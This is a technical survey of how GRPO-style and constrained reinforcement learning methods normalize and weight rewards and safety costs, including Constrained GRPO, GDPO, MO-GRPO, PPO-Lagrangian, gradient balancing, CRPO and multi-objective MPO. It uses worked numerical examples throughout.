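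Suppose two of eight answers to a math problem are correct and earn a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one has −0.58. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that dividing by each group's standard deviation gives questions unequal weights. If one answer in eight is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, so one point of raw reward becomes 3.0 after division. With four correct answers, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the same point becomes 2.0. The Dr. GRPO variant avoids this by centering the scores without dividing them.

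### One batch, two groups

When each output has both a reward and a cost, the code can either combine them and standardize the result, or standardize each separately and then combine them. Suppose the weights are 0.9 on reward and 0.1 on cost, and a batch contains two groups of four outputs, one where only the reward varies and one where only the cost varies.

| | Only reward varies | Only cost varies |
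|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Costs | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.9 × reward − 0.1 × cost | 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 |
| Standard deviation of that sum | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Combined, then standardized | 1, 1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| Standardized, then combined | 0.9, 0.9, −0.9, −0.9 | −0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |

Suppose reward has a weight of 0.9 and cost a weight of 0.1, and that the samples in one group differ only in reward while those in another differ only in cost. Combining the weighted reward and cost before standardizing within each group cancels the weights. Both groups then influence the policy equally, even though cost was meant to matter a ninth as much as reward. A cost weight of 0.001 would give the same advantages. Standardizing reward and cost separately before weighting and combining them preserves the weights.

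Groups in which only the reward or only the cost can vary are common. If the model always solves an easy problem, every response in the group earns the same reward, so only the cost can vary. The cost is constant on prompts where the model never breaks a rule, which leaves only the reward to vary.

### Standardizing components with fixed weights

Researchers first studied the order of combining and normalizing in training with several rewards and no constraints. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) showed that combining first favors whichever reward varies most. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between reward i and the final advantage is σ_i/σ, where σ_i and σ are the standard deviations of reward i and the summed reward. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. MO-GRPO instead standardizes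 each reward within the group and then adds the results. Each of K uncorrelated rewards then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage (0.71 for two rewards), regardless of its units.

Their translation experiments show that combining rewards before normalizing them can fail badly. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90, but accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and the model eventually stopped using Japanese characters. MO-GRPO raised readability to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. When a separate language model compared each method's translations with the untrained model's, it preferred GRPO's 35.6% of the time and MO-GRPO's 68.8%. In a similar test with Chinese, 68.7% of GRPO's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO and 14.7% before training.

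But standardizing within groups may not be what solved the problem. Ichihara and colleagues also normalized each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation, estimated once from older translation data. Training with these constants didn't sacrifice accuracy for readability either, and MO-GRPO was only slightly better. The researchers concluded that a reasonable reward scale matters more than per-group normalization, although fixed constants became unreliable when the text came from different domains.

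They also acknowledge that equal weights can be wrong when one objective matters more, as with safety and style. When they trained Qwen to follow instructions using conflicting preference and length scores, MO-GRPO barely changed the model, moving the preference score from 5.55 to 5.51 and the length score from 0.42 to 0.44. The researchers consider this the right outcome when both objectives matter, but someone who cared more about preference would have chosen GRPO, which scored 5.81 on preference and 0.36 on length.

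Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, arrived at the same method while looking at a different problem. Suppose two outputs each face two pass/fail rewards. If one output fails both, combining first gives the other the same advantage (0.71) whether it passes one or both. Standardizing first gives it 0.71 for passing one and 1.41 for passing both. GDPO then standardizes the summed advantages over the whole batch, which keeps the policy's step size steady as the number of rewards grows. (The paper also claims that GDPO gives non-zero advantages to three outputs with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 1. With equal weights, the two standardized rewards cancel exactly.)

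*BalCapRL* (2026) gives a more general form of this argument. Outputs with the same weighted sum always receive the same advantage when the code combines the terms before standardizing, but usually receive different advantages when it standardizes each term first. *BalCapRL* treats this difference as useful information. In a constrained problem it is an error, because the policy should maximize R − λC, and two outputs with the same R − λC are equally good.

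GDPO still beat GRPO in most of its tests. When Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to call software tools, average accuracy over five runs was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. The output format was correct 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Centering without dividing gave an accuracy of 29.3% and never produced the correct format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. This difference in scale may explain the format failure. On a competition math benchmark, where answers were supposed to stay under 4,000 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and it exceeded the length limit less often with GDPO.

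The weights were still hard to choose after standardizing. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.5, the share of overlong answers hardly changed, because short answers are much easier to learn than correct ones. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this change raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the same benchmark from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

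### The shared denominator

Constrained GRPO learns the weights instead. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues use indicator costs and write each limit as a rate. A softmax keeps the weights on reward and costs positive and summing to one. With a single cost, λ_R = 1 − λ_C, and the ratio λ_C/λ_R plays the role of λ in PPO-Lagrangian. Girgis and colleagues use the term "scalarized rewards" for combining reward and costs before standardizing, and "scalarized advantages" for standardizing each one before combining them.

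Their main theorem concerns combining first. For one group, let N_R be the average, over the outputs, of the centered reward times the gradient of the output's log-probability, and let N_C be the same for cost. Let S = λ_R R − λ_C C, with standard deviation σ_S. Before clipping, the policy update is

g = (λ_R N_R − λ_C N_C) / σ_S.

Leaving the softmax aside, the update responds to a change in λ_C as

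∂g/∂λ_C = −N_C/σ_S + g · Cov(S, C)/σ_S².

The −N_C/σ_S term is the intended stronger push away from cost. The covariance term appears because σ_S also depends on λ_C. Girgis and colleagues conclude that changing one multiplier also changes the relative weight of the reward and the other constraints. They support this by rewriting the advantage in terms of standardized components, which gives the standardized cost a weight of λ_Cσ_C/σ_S rather than λ_C, and the standardized reward a weight of λ_Rσ_R/σ_S.

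For a single group, the conclusion doesn't hold in raw units. The covariance term is a multiple of g, so it changes the update's length but not its direction. As in the previous section, standardizing the combined signal doesn't change the weight on raw cost relative to raw reward, which here is λ_C/λ_R. The weights in the rewritten formula have a different ratio only because they apply to standardized components. Standardizing reward and cost separately before combining them does change the ratio in raw units, to λ_Cσ_R/(λ_Rσ_C).

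The distortion appears when a batch contains several groups, because each group's σ_S responds differently to λ_C. Suppose a third of the groups vary only in reward, a third only in cost, and a third in both, independently. Let every reward or cost that varies have a standard deviation of 0.5, and let the raw gradients be the same wherever they aren't zero. The table shows the weight on raw cost relative to raw reward, summed over the batch.

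| λ_C | Intended ratio λ_C/λ_R | Combined first | Standardized first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.8 | 9 |

When the code combines first, the ratio stays between 0.5 and 2 however close λ_C gets to 0 or 1, so the dual update can't move the penalty outside that range. If the constrained optimum is at a ratio of 0.1, λ_C falls towards 0 while the policy remains far safer than the limit requires. If it is at a ratio of 5, λ_C rises towards 1 and the policy still breaks the limit.

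### What standardizing first optimizes

Standardizing rewards and costs before combining them removes the shared denominator, but Girgis and colleagues concede that it doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective. Batch-wide standardization preserves the constrained optimum because every sample shares the same two standard deviations, but in GRPO each group has its own.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that for pass/fail scores and very large groups, GRPO follows the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p), where p is the success rate on a prompt. With indicator costs, p is the violation rate, so the policy step reduces the average of 2·arcsin(√p) over prompts, while the dual update compares the average of p with the limit.

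These two averages can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy breaks a rule on 3% of its outputs for each of two prompts, and another breaks it on 0% for one prompt and 8% for the other. The average violation rates are 3% and 4%, but the averages of 2·arcsin(√p) are 0.35 and 0.29. The policy step therefore favors the second policy, even though it has more violations and would break a 3.5% limit that the first policy meets.

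Small groups largely remove this problem. With groups of eight, a reduction of one percentage point in the violation rate is weighted about 2.6 on prompts where violations are rare and 1.9 on prompts where half the outputs are violations. In the large-group limit, the weight grows without bound as violations become rare. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that for scores of 0 or 1 in groups of eight, dividing by the group's standard deviation stays within a factor of 1.51 of dividing by a constant. Standardizing first is therefore close to the plain Lagrangian when costs are indicators, rewards are pass/fail and groups are small.

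Centering each component within the group, without dividing it, would follow the Lagrangian gradient up to a constant factor and avoid the shared denominator. But none of the baselines that Girgis and colleagues list does this. Their experiments compare two ways of standardizing, so they can't show that standardizing is necessary.

### Tests of Constrained GRPO

In the simplest test, an agent has to reach a goal on a 10 × 10 grid. A fifth of the tiles are lava, and the agent's battery loses 5% of its charge at each step unless the agent stops to recharge. The agent incurs one cost for stepping on lava and another for letting the battery fall below 10%, each with a limit of 0.01. Girgis and colleagues trained with groups of eight for 512,000 episodes, using five random seeds.

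Combining the reward and costs before standardizing them drove both costs almost to zero early in training and kept them there, even though the learned multipliers were small. Standardizing each one first let both costs rise towards their limits, and the runs differed less between seeds. In tests with fixed weights, a lava weight of just 0.01 was enough to bring lava visits close to their minimum when the signals were combined first. Standardizing first gave more gradual control, and the agent reached the goal more often.

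The batch example predicts this for small λ_C. The agent earns a reward only if it reaches the goal, so an untrained agent produces many groups in which every attempt fails. Only the costs vary in those groups, so combining reward and cost before normalizing gives the costs full weight even when λ_C is small.

The driving test used a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to plan four-second trajectories for scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark. At-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction each had a limit of 1%. The reward averaged progress, comfort and similar measures. NAVSIM's own score for a scene is zero if the plan breaks any safety rule. Stage 1 uses real scenes, and stage 2 uses synthetic scenes in which the car starts from a disturbed position and must correct its course.

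| Method | Score, stage 1 | Score, stage 2 | Stays in drivable area, stage 1 | Progress, stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 0.887 | 0.868 |
| Constrained GRPO, standardized first | 0.774 | 0.516 | 0.928 | 0.796 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 0.891 | 0.721 |

Standardizing before combining had the best score in stage 1, and PPO-Lagrangian had the best in stage 2. With fixed weights tuned by hand, the stage 1 score was also higher when standardizing came first (0.623) than when combining came first (0.463).

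The training curves show the opposite failure to the one in the grid. When the code combined the terms before standardizing them, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum of 1, but compliance stayed below the required 99% and progress kept improving. This is probably because all 16 plans in a group stayed on the road in many scenes, so only progress and comfort varied, and standardizing the combined terms gave them full weight however small λ_R was. When the code standardized first, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps and progress fell.

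The stage 1 result is less certain than it appears in the table, because the paper gives one value per method, with no spread across seeds, and stage 1 has only 450 scenes. The gap of 0.031 between the two orders is equivalent to 14 scenes changing from zero to a perfect score. The stage 2 gap is larger, at 0.080, and was measured on 5,462 scenes.

The last test used grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. The model was rewarded for short answers, with constraints on correctness, formatting and whether the answer was an integer. The required rate of correct answers depended on the size of the model.

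| Parameters | Correctness required in training | PPO-Lagrangian | GDPO | Combined first | Standardized first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.75 | 0.604 | 0.629 | 0.640 | 0.712 |
| 3 billion | 0.90 | 0.642 | 0.770 | 0.751 | 0.802 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.891 | 0.768 | 0.731 | 0.887 |

Standardizing first gave more correct answers than combining first at every model size. At 7 billion parameters, PPO-Lagrangian was slightly more accurate than standardizing first, but its answers averaged 328 tokens compared with 257. GDPO averaged 127 tokens at that size, but it had no correctness requirement, so its lower accuracy may only reflect a different trade-off between accuracy and length.

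The paper reports that the runs met all their thresholds on the training problems and calls the drop on the test problems small, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. For the largest models, the drop was about 6 percentage points for PPO-Lagrangian and for standardizing first, but 22 for combining first. Either the combining-first run generalized unusually badly or it never met its threshold on the training problems.

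### How groups lose severity

Indicator costs hide a weakness that both orders share. Suppose seven of eight outputs have no cost and one has a cost of c. The group mean is c/8 and the standard deviation is c√7/8, so the violator's standardized cost is

(7c/8) / (c√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65.

Because c cancels, the policy step treats a cost of 1 and a cost of 100 identically. If the rewards are equal, combining rewards and costs before normalizing also gives the violator an advantage of −2.65, whatever the multiplier. The dual update still depends on the size of the cost if it uses raw costs, but a larger multiplier penalizes mild and severe violations alike.

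A severe violation can also mask the effect of a mild one in the same group. If six outputs cost 0, one costs 1 and one costs 100, the standardized costs are −0.38, −0.35 and 2.65. The output that costs 1 is scored almost the same as the safe outputs, and because its cost is below the group average, the cost term makes it more probable.

*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang et al., 2025) describes the same problem for rewards, where a wrong answer receives a positive advantage if the other answers in its group are worse. It replaces the group mean with a fixed correctness threshold whenever the mean is below it, so that no wrong answer can have a positive advantage. Models trained this way on coding did better on math than models trained with GRPO, and those trained on math did better on coding. A similar rule for costs would subtract the smaller of the group mean and an acceptable cost. In the example,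 an acceptable cost of 0.5 would give the mild violator a centered cost of 0.5 instead of −11.6.

The opposite error is to exaggerate trivial differences. *CONCUR* (2026) gives the example of a group of eight correct answers, one of which scores slightly lower on a secondary measure. After separate standardization, that answer's advantage is −2.47, however small the difference. (The paper divides by G − 1 when it computes the variance; dividing by G would give −2.65.) In another group, four answers are wrong and also score zero on the secondary measure, but with equal weights each has an advantage of only −1.87. Training therefore discourages a correct answer with a negligible flaw more strongly than a wrong one.

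Graded scores make it more likely that group standardization will turn a small difference in reward into a large advantage. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* scored recommendations by the share of people who had named an item. After standardization, a list with an item that one person in 40 had named could get the same advantage as a list with an item that all 40 had named. In one run, a language model trained on these scores diverged after about 850 steps. Using the standard deviation of the whole batch avoided this, although another model trained well with group standardization once the researchers controlled the length of its outputs.

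*Cord* (2026) also raises a statistical objection to dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, which depends on the output whose advantage it scales. The usual proof that the policy gradient is unbiased therefore no longer applies, and the paper leaves its advantages unstandardized.

### Rare penalties and denominator floors

Standardizing safety costs separately is risky because they are often zero for almost every output. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward with several guardrails, which are penalties that are zero unless something goes wrong. Standardizing every component gave the guardrails as much influence as the terms they were meant to protect. The revised method leaves the guardrails out of the standardized set, sets a minimum standard deviation, clips the standardized scores, and blends the result with the ordinary GRPO advantage. This removed the guardrails'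 excess influence in a calculation on stored groups of outputs, not in a training run.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of training logs, reports four failed runs with variants of GDPO. It attributes two of the failures to a diluted training signal and recommends giving secondary rewards only to correct answers. One of the other two runs was unstable and the other ran out of memory, so the logs are weak evidence about normalization.

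A-GRPO, the method in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, uses a floor in a control problem. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed simulated a hybrid vehicle for 3,605 steps, at the end of which the battery had to be between 54.8% and 55.2% full. A group consists of 48 simulated trips. The code subtracts penalties from the reward first, adds up the remaining return G_t from each step t, and standardizes it across the group:

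A_t = (G_t − mean(G_t)) / max(σ_t, φ_t),  with  φ_t = c · mean(|G_t|) + ν.

Here c and ν are small positive constants. When the trips nearly agree, the floor φ_t applies and the advantages stay proportional to the raw differences, so they still reflect severity. For example, suppose the mean return is −234, c is 0.01 and ν is negligible, so the floor is 2.34. If one trip in an otherwise identical group has a penalty of 1, its advantage is −0.42. With a penalty of 10, it is −4.2. Without the floor, it would be −6.9 in both cases.

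The method adds terms that depend directly on whether the trip met the battery constraint and how far it missed. Because the code adds them after standardizing, their size doesn't depend on σ_t, but they can still be too large. A bonus of 0.5 for meeting the constraint worked, while a bonus of 1, about one standard deviation of the advantages, made the policy collapse.

Over the last fifth of training, A-GRPO met the constraint on 75.4% of trips (averaged over four seeds) and PPO-Lagrangian on 27.4% (averaged over three). A-GRPO's average return was within 3.7% of the best possible value. The multiplier stayed near its cap of 350 throughout, so it behaved much like a fixed penalty. In a sweep of its value, the success rate was 39.8% at 100, 79.7% at 350 and 49.2% at 1,000.

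None of this shows how much the floor contributed, because A-GRPO also differs from PPO-Lagrangian in having no critic and in its extra constraint terms. The ablations, all run with the same seed, varied settings such as the penalty, those extra terms, the number of simulated trips and the length of training, but none removed the floor or replaced the per-step standard deviations with a single one.

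## Balancing gradients and other ways to remove scale dependence

An engineer can also leave the rewards, costs and advantages in raw units and correct only the policy update. The simplest correction is to divide the update by 1 + λ, which most PPO-Lagrangian code already does.

### Dividing by 1 + λ

Stooke and colleagues apply this division to the combined gradient, while SafePO and Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SoNIC*, a method for robots that drive through crowds, apply it to the combined advantage. The update becomes a weighted average,

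(1 − u)∇J_R − u∇J_C,  with  u = λ/(1 + λ),

so it can't be longer than the longer of the two gradients. But the length of the cost gradient depends on the units of cost. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and are at right angles. At λ = 9, the update has a length of 0.91. If the engineer logs costs as ten times larger and keeps λ, the length becomes 9.0.

Converting λ to the new units restores the direction of the update but not its length. With λ = μ/α and both gradients in raw units, the update is

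α/(α + μ) · (∇J_R − μ∇J_C).

At μ = 1, the factor in front is 0.5 for α = 1 and about 0.001 for α = 0.001, which is the value of α when cost is logged as a fraction of a 1,000-step episode. The cost function itself can also include such a constant. Yao and colleagues compute the cost as a constant times the depth of the robot's intrusion into a buffer zone around pedestrians, and they set the cost limit in proportion. This constant acts as α, and dividing by 1 + λ doesn't cancel it.

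Training the policy with Adam cancels a constant factor like this, but less completely when λ changes quickly. Adam averages squared gradients over roughly the last thousand steps, or about 125 iterations at the eight gradient steps per iteration that Stooke and colleagues used. If λ jumps from 0 to 9 while the cost gradient is small, the policy's steps can be almost ten times too short for much of that time.

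Adam also can't cancel the factor when the loss contains other terms. Many implementations add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random, and don't divide it by 1 + λ. With a divisor of 1,001, an entropy coefficient of 0.01 has the same effect as a coefficient of about 10 in an undivided loss. Yao and colleagues left out the entropy bonus, but their policy shares layers with the reward critic. In those layers, the critic's gradient keeps its size while the policy's shrinks, so Adam's updates to them depend mostly on the critic's gradient.

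### Matching the lengths of the gradients

Stooke and colleagues proposed a stronger correction in 2020, which rescales the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient before weighting the two:

(1 − u)∇J_R − uβ∇J_C,  with  β = ‖∇J_R‖/‖∇J_C‖.

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. Multiplying all costs by α multiplies ∇J_C by α and divides β by α, so their product doesn't change. Multiplying all rewards by ρ multiplies both terms by ρ, which changes only the length of the update.

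For example, take a policy with two parameters, a reward gradient of (3, 4), a cost gradient of (0, 2) and λ = 1, so u = 0.5.

| | ∇J_R | ∇J_C | β | Update without β | Update with β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | (3, 4) | (0, 2) | 2.5 | (1.5, 1) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Costs × 10 | (3, 4) | (0, 20) | 0.25 | (1.5, −8) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Rewards × 10 | (30, 40) | (0, 2) | 25 | (15, 19) | (15, −5) |

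Only the second parameter affects cost. Without β, the update raises the cost in the first and third rows and lowers it sharply in the second. With β, the update has the same direction in all three rows, and the equivalent multiplier in the original units is always λβ = 2.5.

### The reward-rescaling test

Stooke and colleagues tested the ratio on the Safety Gym task in which a simple robot drives to goals under a cost limit of 25. They multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. They updated λ with their proportional-integral (PI) rule, using gains of K_I = 0.001 on the accumulated violation and K_P = 0.1 on the current violation.

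Without β, the three runs learned very differently. The run with tenfold rewards behaved as if both gains were ten times smaller, and its λ had not reached its final value when training ended. With β, the curves for cost, return and λ were nearly identical across the hundredfold range of rewards. The researchers report similar results without the proportional term and on a harder task with a four-legged robot. The extra runs without β also confirmed the theory's scaling rule, since training followed the same course with K_I = 0.1 for tenfold rewards, 0.01 for the original rewards and 0.001 for rewards divided by ten.

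This test covers only changes in reward scale, which are the easier case because rewards never enter the dual update. Even with β, the violation is still measured in units of cost. With the plain dual rule, the effective dual step is αηβ, where β is the ratio in raw units. If the researchers had multiplied the costs and the limit by 10, the policy step would not have changed at any given λ, but λ would have moved as if both gains were ten times larger. No later work appears to have run the test with scaled costs. Stooke and colleagues also suggested that running normalization of rewards and costs might have a similar effect, but left this for others to investigate.

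Their list of hyperparameters includes a cost scaling of 1/10 but doesn't specify whether it also applies to the violation. An engineer who copies their gains has to check the code, because scaling the violation changes the multiplier's speed by a factor of ten.

Stooke and colleagues tried another ratio based on how much the policy changes. For a reward-only step and a cost-only step, they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the resulting policy and the current one, then used the ratio of the two divergences as β. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. This worked, but the runs were less uniform. One possible reason is that for small steps, the divergence grows with the square of the step length. With plain gradient steps, multiplying the rewards by 10 would then multiply β by 100 instead of 10, which overcorrects. Taking the square root of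 the ratio would fix this.

### What the multiplier means after balancing

Stooke and colleagues chose this ratio partly because it tends to make λ⋆ equal to 1. With exact gradients, λ⋆ is exactly 1 on every task where the limit binds. The KKT conditions give ∇J_R = μ⋆∇J_C at the optimum, so the ratio of the gradients' lengths, β, is μ⋆, and λ⋆ = μ⋆/β = 1.

However, the same equality holds for the best policy under any other binding limit. The toy problem from the second section shows the consequence. There, the policy is a single number x, the reward is −½(x − 2)², the cost is x and the limit is 1. With β, the policy follows

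dx/dt = (2 − x) · (1 − λ)/(1 + λ)

for x below 2. A fixed λ below 1 takes x all the way to 2, as if there were no cost, and a fixed λ above 1 lowers x forever. At λ = 1, x stays wherever it is. λ therefore no longer sets a price that determines where training stops, but only the direction and speed at which the policy moves along the trade-off between reward and cost.

This also removes the damping. Let e = x − 1 be the violation in raw units. With the plain dual rule, small deviations from the optimum follow

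e″ + ½αη·e = 0,

which is a spring without friction. At η = 0.05, the cost swings around the limit with a period of about 40 for α = 1 and about 13 for α = 10, and the swings never fade. With division by 1 + λ but no β, the equation at α = 1 has an additional friction term of ½e′. The PI rule adds friction of its own, ½αK_P·e′, which makes it a good partner for balanced gradients.

Real gradients are noisy, and noise restores some of the lost damping because the measured length of the reward gradient then changes less as the policy moves. Noise may also explain a result from Spoor and colleagues, whose code balances the gradients in this way. At a limit of 25, the best fixed multipliers they found ranged from 0.73 to 4.33 across tasks, rather than being 1 on every task. PPO's clipping and unfinished training could contribute too.

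### Noisy and vanishing gradients

Noise makes measured gradients longer on average, and it lengthens the shorter gradient by a larger factor. Suppose the true reward and cost gradients have lengths of 1 and 0.1, so β should be 10. If each estimate also contains independent noise of length 0.5, the measured lengths are typically about 1.12 and 0.51, which gives β = 2.2 and makes the penalty less than a quarter of its intended strength. Collecting four times as much data halves the noise and raises β to 3.8, so the batch size affects the trade-off even if λ and the units stay the same.

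Stooke and colleagues smoothed β with a moving average that keeps 90% of the old value at each iteration. This reduces random fluctuations but not the systematic error, since every estimate in the average is too low.

A cost gradient close to zero causes the opposite problem. When a batch contains no unsafe steps, the cost gradient consists of critic errors, and β scales it up to the length of the reward gradient. This does no harm if λ is zero, but otherwise the policy learns from the errors, as it does when the code standardizes cost advantages in a batch without violations. Using a moving average of β can prolong this problem. If β is usually 2 and a single batch gives 1,000, the average jumps to about 102 and takes almost 40 iterations to fall below 4. Averaging the two gradient lengths separately before dividing is safer, because one batch with no cost gradient then raises β by only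 11%.

The reward gradient can vanish too, for example when an engineer first trains a robot without a constraint and then adds one. In the toy problem, such a robot starts at x = 2, where the reward gradient is zero. This makes β zero, so the penalty has no effect and x never moves, however large λ becomes. With noisy gradients and Adam, the policy would probably start moving, but the penalty would initially be proportional to the noise in the reward gradient.

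Balancing also leaves the dual learning rate to be tuned. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes this setting by solving a small optimization problem for λ at each update. To make the solution change smoothly with the cost, it adds a quadratic penalty on λ. In the simplest version of this idea, λ minimizes λ(d − J_C) + ½κλ², which gives

λ = (J_C − d)/κ

when the cost is over the limit. The choice of units now affects κ instead of η. Tenfold costs would raise λ tenfold with the same κ, although λ should fall to a tenth. The method also uses the variance of the cost to control how strongly λ responds. If κ were proportional to that variance, it would grow by a factor of 100 and λ would fall to a tenth, as required.

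### When reward and cost pull in opposite directions

Matching the gradients' lengths doesn't change the angle between them. If actions that earn more reward also incur more cost, ∇J_R and ∇J_C point in similar directions and the two terms of the update nearly cancel. At λ = 1 and an angle of 20 degrees, the balanced update is 17% as long as the reward gradient, so noise can easily dominate it. The terms should cancel fully at the constrained optimum, but near-cancellation elsewhere slows training.

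*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by removing the part of the reward gradient that changes the cost:

∇J_R − m∇J_C,  with  m = (∇J_R · ∇J_C)/‖∇J_C‖².

In the two-parameter example, m is 8/4 = 2 and the result is (3, 0), which raises the reward and leaves the cost unchanged for small steps. Multiplying the costs by ten reduces m to 0.2 and gives the same result. The coefficient m acts as a multiplier that the code recalculates at every update, so it needs no dual learning rate. The method still has to bring the policy back when its cost drifts away from the limit, which requires a cost measurement in the same units as the limit. It also divides by the squared length of the cost gradient, so m becomes unreliable when that gradient is mostly noise.

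The policy step in Constrained Policy Optimization doesn't depend on the units of cost either. In the form given by *CSPO*, multiplying the costs and the limit by α multiplies both sides of the cost constraint by α, so the permitted updates stay the same. This holds provided the code doesn't mix standardized cost advantages with a raw constraint violation.

### Alternating between reward and cost

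CRPO, which Lee and colleagues included in their tests on a legged robot, never adds reward and cost together. Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, describe three steps per iteration:

1. Estimate the expected episode cost of the current policy.
2. If the cost is at most the limit plus a tolerance, update the policy to increase reward and ignore cost.
3. Otherwise, update the policy to reduce cost and ignore reward. If several costs are too high, choose any one of them.

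There is no multiplier, so the code needs no initial multiplier value or dual learning rate. The limit and the tolerance are in units of cost, so an engineer who changes the units has to convert both.

Whether CRPO is otherwise independent of scale depends on how it updates the policy. The version that Xu and colleagues analyze mathematically uses the same step size for reward and cost, and each step is proportional to the estimated values. Multiplying the costs by ten therefore makes the cost steps ten times longer. Their experiments used trust region policy optimization, which limits each update to a set KL divergence from the old policy, so a cost step changes the policy by about the same amount whatever the units of cost.

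Other optimizers can bring scale dependence back. Suppose a single Adam optimizer handles both reward and cost steps, and the cost gradient is ten times as long as the reward gradient. Adam divides both by the same running average, so the cost steps remain about ten times as long. Giving each objective its own optimizer avoids this.

The share q of steps that reduce cost replaces the multiplier, and the average update has the same form as the balanced gradient, with q in place of u. If steps have a fixed length and the policy stays near its cost limit, about half of the updates will reverse the cost increases caused by the other half.

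Xu and colleagues compared CRPO with a Lagrangian method on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm. Each task had two constraints, and they averaged the results over ten random seeds. CRPO followed the limits closely and met them sooner, while the Lagrangian method was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lax. The Lagrangian method's best dual learning rate was 0.005 on the pole task and 0.0005 on the arm task. CRPO's tolerance did not need such tuning, because values from 0.5 to 10 gave almost the same learning curves on the arm task. A tolerance of 10 permits 10 units of cost above the limit, so this result probably holds only where 10 units are a small part of the total cost.

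When training switches completely between objectives, a policy barely over the tolerance gets the same full cost step as one far over it, and noise in the cost estimate can trigger the wrong kind of step. Training also produces no estimate of the shadow price, so the engineer doesn't learn how much reward relaxing the limit would add. Reward and violation provably approach their targets at a rate of 1/√T after T iterations, but the proof applies to a policy picked at random from the iterations that passed the cost check, not to the final policy. In tests by Lee and colleagues, CRPO earned less reward than any other constrained algorithm, with each algorithm at its selected settings.

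*Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later made the switch less abrupt by introducing a band around the limit in which the policy learns from both objectives. Above the band, the policy only reduces cost, and below it, the policy only increases reward. *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (2024) adopted the same band. Its edges are two more thresholds in units of cost.

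When the two objectives conflict inside the band, the method removes from each gradient the part that works against the other. The combined update still depends on the units. In the two-parameter example, the reward part becomes (3, 0) and the cost-reducing part becomes (0.96, −0.72), for a sum of (3.96, −0.72). If the costs are multiplied by ten, the second part becomes ten times as long, and the sum, now (12.6, −7.2), points in a different direction. To correct for this, the code would also have to match the lengths of the two parts or choose their weights for the units in use.

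### A separate budget for each objective

Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, give each objective a limit on how far it can change the policy. Their method, multi-objective MPO, builds on maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MPO) and trains a separate critic Q_k for each objective k. The code first finds an improved distribution over actions for each objective,

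q_k(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) · exp(Q_k(s, a)/τ_k),

where a lower temperature τ_k shifts the distribution further towards actions with high values. The code chooses τ_k so that the average KL divergence between q_k and the old policy equals a budget ε_k. It then trains the new policy to imitate all the improved distributions at once, with another limit on the total change.

Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and one objective gives them values of 1 and 0. A budget of 0.11 leads to a temperature of 1 and probabilities of 73% and 27%. If the engineer multiplies this objective by 20, the values become 20 and 0. At the old temperature, the better action would have a probability of almost 100%, which would require a budget of 0.69. To stay within 0.11, the code raises the temperature to 20, which returns the probabilities to 73% and 27%. For a cost, the objective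 would be −Q_C, and α would cancel in the same way.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested how reward scale affects multi-objective MPO on a problem with three actions and two objectives. They compared it with MPO trained on a weighted sum of the rewards, using settings that favored the first objective, the second or neither. When they multiplied the first objective's rewards by 20, the weighted-sum policy chose the best action for that objective under all three settings, while the policies from multi-objective MPO didn't change.

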